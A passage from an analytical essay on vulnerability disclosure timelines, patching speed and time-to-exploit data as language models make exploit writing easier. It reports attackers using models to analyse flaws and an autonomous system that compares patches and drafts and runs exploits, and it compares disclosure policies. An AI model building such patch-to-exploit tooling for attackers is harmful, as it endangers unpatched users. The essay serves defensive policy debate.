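A closer example in the same SiliconANGLE article is APT45, a North Korean group that sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse vulnerabilities and check PoCs. It built a larger stock of exploits this way than it otherwise could have.

The clearest case came in November, when *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Blum, Vanderlee and colleagues) reported on an attacker's system that turns patches into exploits without human involvement. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes how the system continuously compares web applications before and after each patch, drafts an exploit when it identifies a likely flaw, and runs it. Google found the system on an exposed server along with data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French websites. Two months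 earlier, Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks of this kind. The stolen data may not have come from the AI-written exploits, since the server also held scripts for guessing passwords, but someone had clearly built AI patch comparison into an attack operation.

Riley's other example is a pair of flaws in PaperCut's print-management servers, which attackers exploited as zero-days in late August. After disclosure, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, attackers began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations and probably also relied on language models. As with the SharePoint flaw, TTE doesn't reflect the later campaign, although that campaign may have done more damage than the zero-day attacks and is the part that AI probably made easier.

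No one knows how much of this activity Google misses. The operator of the patch-comparison system left a server open to the internet, and the criminals in May left obvious traces of a model in their code. More careful attackers would avoid these mistakes. Riley reports that autonomous tools currently leave conspicuous traces, which makes them easier to catch than a person who asks a model for help and then runs the exploit by hand.

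### Why few AI-found flaws come under attack

VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 look more reassuring. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws that researchers had discovered with AI's help and found evidence of attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%. That is about the same as the rate for all flaws in that period, and Garrity concludes that the data so far suggest AI-assisted discovery has been "overhyped".

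But this count depends on who found the flaw, not on how attackers exploited it. It would exclude a flaw that a person found, even if an attacker used AI to exploit it an hour after the patch. It would include the BeyondTrust flaw even if the attackers didn't use a language model. The low rate therefore doesn't show whether AI is speeding up exploitation, and a high rate wouldn't have shown it either.

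It isn't very firm evidence about discovery either. With only 14 cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Many of the flaws were also new, so attackers had little time to use them. Google's study found that half of the flaws it considered likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others, so there is reason to expect the exploitation rate to rise. But researchers report these flaws to vendors so that they can fix them before attackers find them, and a low rate may be partly due to vendors doing so in time.

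### Whether the averages have moved

Most of the fall in Mandiant's average time-to-exploit happened too early for AI agents to have caused it. The average fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had happened by 2023. The GPT-4 agent that exploited 15 known flaws dates from 2024. Even in 2025, the models that Zhao and colleagues tested could write reliable proof-of-concept exploits for at most a third of the flaws using only the public material. Language models might have helped individual attackers in 2023, but it's hard to see how they could have caused a decline that began years earlier.

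The latest fall in average time-to-exploit, from −1 day in 2024 to −7 in 2025, came late enough for AI to have contributed. But an average below zero depends heavily on zero-days, so AI would have had to help attackers find unpatched flaws, or exploit flaws whose fixes were public but not yet released. In the foreword to its 2026 report, Mandiant lists personalised deception, malware that queries a language model while it runs, and attempts to copy commercial models as uses of AI, but doesn't include faster exploitation.

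The records for 2026 also show no clear effect, since the medians from Lbath and colleagues and VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within a month both stayed flat. If attackers were using AI on a large scale to turn patches into exploits within hours, VulnCheck's count should be the first to rise.

These records may stop too soon to show AI's effect. VulnCheck's count ends in June 2026 and Google's in August. Z.ai announced GLM 5.3 on 14 August and held back the downloadable version for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The exploitation data therefore barely overlaps with the period in which anyone could download a model able to attack a current browser for $1,000. The flat figures are good evidence that AI hadn't transformed the speed of exploitation by mid-2026, but they are a poor guide to 2027.

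Better data could settle the question. The most useful data series would cover only n-days, measure the time from the patch to the first observed attack, and follow every flaw for the same period. If that time fell after the release of a capable model, and fell most for software whose patches the model can analyze well, AI would be a likely cause. A similar fall for software whose patches models still analyze poorly would suggest another cause, such as quicker detection. Researchers would also need to account for the growing number of disclosures.

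Evidence from the attacks would be stronger. AI companies hold logs of what their users ask, and could compare requests about a patch with the date of the first attack on the flaw it fixes. This won't work for models that attackers run on their own machines. In those cases, investigators depend on finding servers like the one in Google's November report.

Flaws without a public PoC offer another test. If AI now does the work that a published PoC used to save attackers, the time-to-exploit for these flaws should fall towards that of similar flaws with a PoC. Comparing raw averages wouldn't be enough, because researchers choose which flaws to write PoCs for and may well choose the ones attackers would have targeted anyway.

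## What the numbers imply for publishing details

A researcher who finds a flaw has to decide how long to keep it private while the vendor works on a fix, and how much to publish once the fix is out. The two decisions depend on different numbers, though people cite short TTE averages in arguments about both.

Before a patch exists, the decision to publish details depends on how likely an attacker is to find the same flaw. Attackers often exploit flaws before the fix, as shown by the negative average times-to-exploit and by VulnCheck's finding that roughly a quarter of exploited flaws are under attack by the day their CVE record is published. Neither figure measures how often attackers find the flaws that researchers are keeping private.

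Publishing details after a patch can affect the first attacks on n-days, but only later attacks on zero-days, because attackers exploited those before the patch was released. In Mandiant's 2023 sample, 70% of the vulnerabilities were zero-days, so publishing details after the patch could not have affected the first attacks on them.

### The case for waiting

Anthropic uses its Claude models to find flaws in other people's software. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it generally waits 45 days after a patch comes out before publishing full technical details, so that "downstream users" have time to install the fix. The wait falls to 30 days for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Anthropic may extend it if a patch is unusually hard to deploy, or shorten it if the details are already public or would help defenders stop attacks in progress.

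The best argument for waiting to publish details is that organisations patch slowly. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) summarises Verizon's annual report on data breaches, in which the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days. Organisations fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, so the 43 days presumably covers only the flaws they did fix. Attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 31% of breaches.

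Some users can't patch. One cause is what Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, calls the "upstream patch gap": the maintainer of a component has a fix ready, but the companies that build products on it haven't yet passed it on (Willis, 2025). A root-cause analysis published during that time can help an attacker but not the owner of an affected phone.

The patching figures weaken the case for a 30-day wait, though. If the median is 43 days, most of the fixes that organisations eventually install go in after the wait has ended. A wait helps only users who patch during it, and only against attackers who need the details. Slow patching is an argument for waiting much longer than 30 days.

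### The case for publishing with the patch

Tod Beardsley ran CISA's vulnerability response section before joining the security company runZero. In SecurityWeek's *Silent Patches Don't Stop Attackers*, he argues that language models have made patch comparison much easier, so a vendor who says nothing about a fix keeps the flaw secret mainly from defenders. The defenders he lists include penetration testers, engineers who write detection rules, and administrators who must decide which of many patches to install tonight. The vendor's own future programmers may also reintroduce a bug that nobody told them about.

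Beardsley accepts delaying details by a few days to a couple of weeks for hosted services and for products that update almost every user automatically, because those users have no decision to make and lose little from secrecy. Anthropic, by contrast, would wait longest when patches are slow to deploy. Both positions make sense, because Beardsley is considering how a delay harms defenders, while Anthropic is considering what it denies attackers. They disagree about software that people patch slowly and by hand, where both the harm and the benefit of a delay are large.

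The argument is strongest against silent patches, which are Beardsley's main target. An administrator prioritizing patches needs to know how bad a flaw is and how easily someone could exploit it, and a good advisory can give that information without a PoC. But detection engineers and penetration testers need the technical details, so the case for publishing those on patch day depends mostly on their needs.

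### The case for a faster schedule

In 2021, Project Zero began waiting 30 days after a patch was released before publishing details of the flaw, to give users time to install the patch (Willis, 2021). It dropped the rule on 13 November 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) writes that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the wait only creates "a false sense of secrecy". Project Zero now publishes 90 days after it reports a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

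Three days later Anthropic announced a similar cut in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The company says it sees more cases of separate parties finding the same flaw, and that a flaw can no longer be expected to stay private for 90 days. Some open-source maintainers would go further. On a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), one participant was "sorely tempted" to treat any flaw found with a language model as trivially discoverable by others, and to stop handling such flaws in private. Simon Willison, whom Schneier quotes, thinks Madhavapeddy's experience with the cohttp flaw is incompatible with how open-source projects keep new flaws secret.

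Whether a shorter deadline helps depends on the rate of rediscovery, and neither Project Zero nor Anthropic gives one. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At that rate the chance of rediscovery is about 1.4% over 90 days and 0.5% over 30, so the shorter deadline would hardly matter. If AI has raised the yearly figure tenfold, to 57%, the chances become roughly 19% and 7%, and the case for hurrying is much better. (Not every rediscovery is by an attacker, so even these numbers overstate the danger.)

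The drawbacks of a short deadline are easier to see. In the Zero Day Initiative sample that Lbath and colleagues studied, the median fix took more than three months. Those vendors had 120 days and may have worked faster with less time, but if they kept the same pace under a 30-day deadline, more than half of such flaws would be published before a patch existed. Vendors also told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could make them prioritize its reports over more serious ones, or lead vendors who can't meet it to stop trying. Silvanovich phased the change in over 14 months because of these objections, and concedes that delay still has some short-term benefit.

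Open-source maintainers may struggle most to keep up. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or 12%. Many of the reports were probably recent, but the backlog suggests that fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Anthropic tries to include a patch with each report and agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch.

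### What the policies require

Several security companies publish their own disclosure rules. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* treats any patch as public disclosure, and the company issues its own advisory the same day. watchTowr's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets no fixed wait after a patch. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* follows Project Zero's old rule, and depthfirst's *Our Approach to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* has a shorter wait.

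| Organisation | If there is no patch | After a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Publishes 90 days after the report (60 from February 2027, 30 from January 2028) | Same date, however early the patch |
| Anthropic | 90 days; for reports from January 2027, 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others | Full details after 45 days, later 30 |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | Advisory the same day |
| watchTowr | 90 days, negotiable | No fixed wait |
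| Trail of Bits | 90 days | 30 days |
| depthfirst | 90 days | 14 days |

Project Zero's new 90-day rule can still leave time between a patch and the publication of details. The *90+30 policy* it replaced gives the example of a vendor who patches on day 47 and sees the details published on day 77. Under the new rule, they would be published on day 90. Vendors who patch before day 60 now get a longer quiet period than before, and those who patch after day 60 get a shorter one. A shorter deadline can eliminate that period. Under the 30-day rule, details of the same flaw would appear 17 days before its patch.

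Researchers don't always keep to their deadlines either. Garrity counted more than 150 Anthropic findings that were still unpublished after their disclosure date. In November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for the serious flaws that were overdue. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that those flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long.

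The word "details" is also ambiguous. VulnCheck complained that Anthropic's earlier policy promised both details on patch day and a 45-day wait after the patch. The new policy keeps both provisions but shortens the wait to 30 days. They are compatible only if Anthropic shares less than "full technical details" on patch day. Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* is clearer about what gets published. If a vendor misses the 120-day deadline without a good reason, the programme publishes a limited advisory that tells users how to protect themselves.

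Some defenders get details before everyone else. watchTowr warns its clients after notifying the vendor, and VulnCheck may do the same. Beardsley objects to a related scheme at Broadcom, which gives paying customers security fixes for the Spring programming framework before other users get them. Well-funded attackers can buy a subscription and learn from each early patch about a flaw that most users can't yet fix. Selling early details carries the same risk unless the seller checks its customers carefully.

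### Whether publication speeds up attacks

A short gap between publication and attack doesn't show that publication caused the attack. Serious flaws in popular products attract both researchers and attackers, so PoCs and attacks would tend to appear together even if no attacker read a PoC. Researchers also write PoCs in response to attacks. Confounding can also make PoCs look less harmful than they are, if researchers hold them back for the most dangerous flaws and attackers exploit those flaws anyway.

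Mandiant's 2023 data shows no consistent correlation between exploit releases and attacks, so we can infer little from their timing. According to Digitpatrox's *70% of exploited flaws disclosed in 2023 were zero-days*, 75% of exploits were public before attacks began and 25% came out afterwards. Most of Mandiant's flaws were zero-days, so these percentages probably describe only the 41 n-days. Even among those, an exploit released before an attack may not have helped the attacker.

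Mandiant's two case studies are more informative than the overall result. One flaw, in a payments plugin for WordPress, had no known attacks for months after disclosure, then came under attack soon after someone published an exploit. The other, in Fortinet's FortiOS, had public exploits almost at once, but months passed before the first known attack. The analysts' explanation, as reported by Help Net Security, is that the WordPress flaw was simple and suited automated attacks on many websites, whereas the Fortinet flaw required an attacker to corrupt memory on machines with several layers of protection.

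Mandiant uses the WordPress and Fortinet cases to show that exploit release is a poor predictor of attacks. But the cases are also what we'd expect if publication mattered for easy flaws that appeal to opportunists, like the WordPress one, and mattered little for hard ones, like the Fortinet one. Averaging the two kinds together could then hide a real effect, though one example of each can't establish that there is one.

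Most published exploits don't lead to known attacks. Mandiant found no known exploitation for 72% of the 2023 flaws with at least one public PoC or exploit, or for 58% of those with media coverage. The share with known attacks is far lower in VulnCheck's wider collection. Condon's *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* counts public exploits for more than 10,000 flaws with 2025 identifiers. VulnCheck listed about 420 such flaws as exploited that year, so at most about 4% of the flaws with an exploit had known attacks. AI-written PoCs, many of which don't work, have inflated the exploit count.

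Attackers also manage without published exploits. Condon reports that about a third of the 2025 flaws known to feature in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Keeping exploit code private did not stop ransomware groups from using those flaws, though an advisory or root-cause analysis may have helped them. Defenders discovered 56.4% of the ransomware flaws through zero-day attacks, so withholding details after a patch could not have prevented the first attack on each of those. VulnCheck describes the number of new ransomware flaws as small, so neither percentage is very precise.

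The most striking evidence that disclosure matters is the increase in the number of attacks that follows it. In a 2012 study of antivirus records covering 18 flaws from 2008 to 2011, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş found that attack volume rose as much as 100,000-fold after a flaw became public. Attackers had used these flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, so TTE wouldn't reflect the later increase at all.

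The 100,000-fold rise is the largest case, and the ratio can easily be huge when attackers had used a flaw against only a few victims before disclosure. The study suggests that going public draws in many more attackers. But disclosure also brings news coverage, an advisory and usually a patch, so the study can't show how much of the increase came from technical details. Attacks might have risen nearly as much if vendors had announced the same flaws without a PoC.

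Researchers could test this properly by randomly choosing which patched flaws have their details published on patch day and which a month later, then counting attacks on each group. The test would need many flaws. If attackers exploit about 1.3% of AI-found flaws, the rate Garrity measured, about eight of Anthropic's 629 patched flaws would be attacked, or four per group, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

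### What details add once AI can read a patch

Silvanovich treats a gap of zero between patch and exploitation as "a reasonable, though imperfect, model" of what attackers do. If the gap were always zero, publishing details on patch day would not help attackers. The Firefox experiment supports this model for one difficult target, but the failures on Chrome suggest that some patches are still hard to turn into exploits.

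The 2025 models that Zhao and colleagues tested also did much better when the researchers gave them the path from a public page to the faulty code, which a good root-cause analysis often explains. Current agents probably need this information less often, but nobody has measured how much it still helps.

Zero is a poor estimate of the time-to-exploit for a typical flaw. Attackers still leave most patched flaws alone, and VulnCheck's count of early attacks hasn't grown with the number of disclosures. Zero is still a sensible assumption for a vendor planning for emergencies, because the vendor can't tell which flaw attackers will pick.

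Defenders of a delay can reply that it was never meant to stop the best attackers. The AI-built Firefox attacks still took money, time and preparation, whereas a tested public exploit is free to copy and requires far less skill. Such an exploit may be more useful to attackers now that so many PoCs are fake, because those who can't tell good code from bad can rely on a well-known researcher's. The WordPress case fits this argument, and so does the surge of attacks after disclosure, if many of the new attackers were copying others.

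This reply is convincing for simple flaws on large numbers of neglected machines, but it gets weaker as tools improve. If criminals sell or share systems like the one in Google's November report, unskilled attackers won't need the researcher's PoC. TTE can't measure how common this has become, because less capable attackers usually arrive after the first attack. Counts of attackers and victims in the weeks after each patch would be far more useful.

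### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) give the best measurement of what defenders can do with vulnerability details. They ran about 300 cloud servers at a time, constantly changing their internet addresses, and recorded two years of unsolicited traffic. They identified attacks on 63 new flaws and compared the timing of the attacks with the release of rules for intrusion detection systems, which inspect network traffic and can block known attacks. Rules already released when the attacks arrived could have stopped 95% of the traffic. When the researchers used an established model that scores each flaw by the order of events instead of counting traffic, disclosure was effective only 56% of the time.

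The 95% is probably too optimistic. Pauley and colleagues used the rules themselves to recognise attacks, so the total excludes traffic that no rule matched. They also assumed that defenders installed each rule automatically. Still, most of the recognised traffic arrived after a rule was available, and rules are much quicker to install than patches, so they help users who face a long wait for a safe update. watchTowr makes a similar case for its own product, arguing that organisations need to learn within minutes whether they are exposed and then block attacks while they patch.

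But people can write detection rules without the details being public. Pauley and colleagues recommend including rule writers in coordinated disclosure early, so that rules come out with the announcement or before it. This would provide much of the benefit Beardsley wants without giving everyone a PoC. However, more people would know about an unpatched flaw, and Madhavapeddy's case suggests that even a vague leak could be enough for an attacker with an AI agent.

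Project Zero's 2025 experiment with early notices raises the same worry. The notices announce that Project Zero has reported a flaw, before it releases any technical details. CyberScoop quotes Willis calling this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", but withholding the details offers less protection if a model can search the named product and find the flaw itself.

AI also weakens the case for publishing details. If a model can turn a patch into an exploit for an attacker, it can do the same for a security company, which can then write one detection rule for thousands of customers. Published details would then matter less to both sides. Defenders may still gain more from them than attackers do, because an attacker can concentrate on one promising patch while defenders have to consider every patch. Small organisations with no security supplier would gain the most, provided they have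 someone who can use the information.

### Patching speed and the three-day deadline

On 10 June 2026 CISA told US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws faster and leave others for later (CISA, 2026). The order, Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, ranks flaws by four criteria: public exposure, known exploitation, whether attackers can automate the attack, and technical impact (FedRAMP, 2026). Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four, and they must also check whether attackers have already got in, according to CyberScoop. Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines.

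Paubox reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Three days is a realistic target only because agencies can postpone so many other fixes.

Both sides can cite the directive and Verizon's figures. Those who favour waiting can point out that BOD 26-04 doesn't bind private companies, whose median of 43 days leaves them exposed long after any PoC comes out. Those who favour prompt publication can answer that nobody can sort flaws into CISA's groups without knowing their impact and whether attackers can automate exploitation. This supports publishing a detailed advisory on patch day, but not necessarily a working exploit.

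People who want a faster schedule would change how organizations patch. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends automatic updates wherever an outage would be tolerable, and fixing internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. Defenders who follow this advice would treat a published exploit as a reason to hurry. If many do, publishing a PoC could protect some users by speeding up their patches, while endangering those who can't keep up.

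Garrity thinks VulnCheck's data explains the three-day deadline, including the share of flaws already exploited by the day of the CVE record. But a patching deadline that starts on that day can't prevent those attacks, so they are a better argument for the directive's other requirement, the search for intruders. A flaw must already be under attack to meet all four criteria for the three-day rule, so at least one attacker has a working exploit before the rule applies. Deciding whether to publish details is harder when a flaw has a patch and nobody has attacked it yet, and an agency may have much longer than three days to install that patch.
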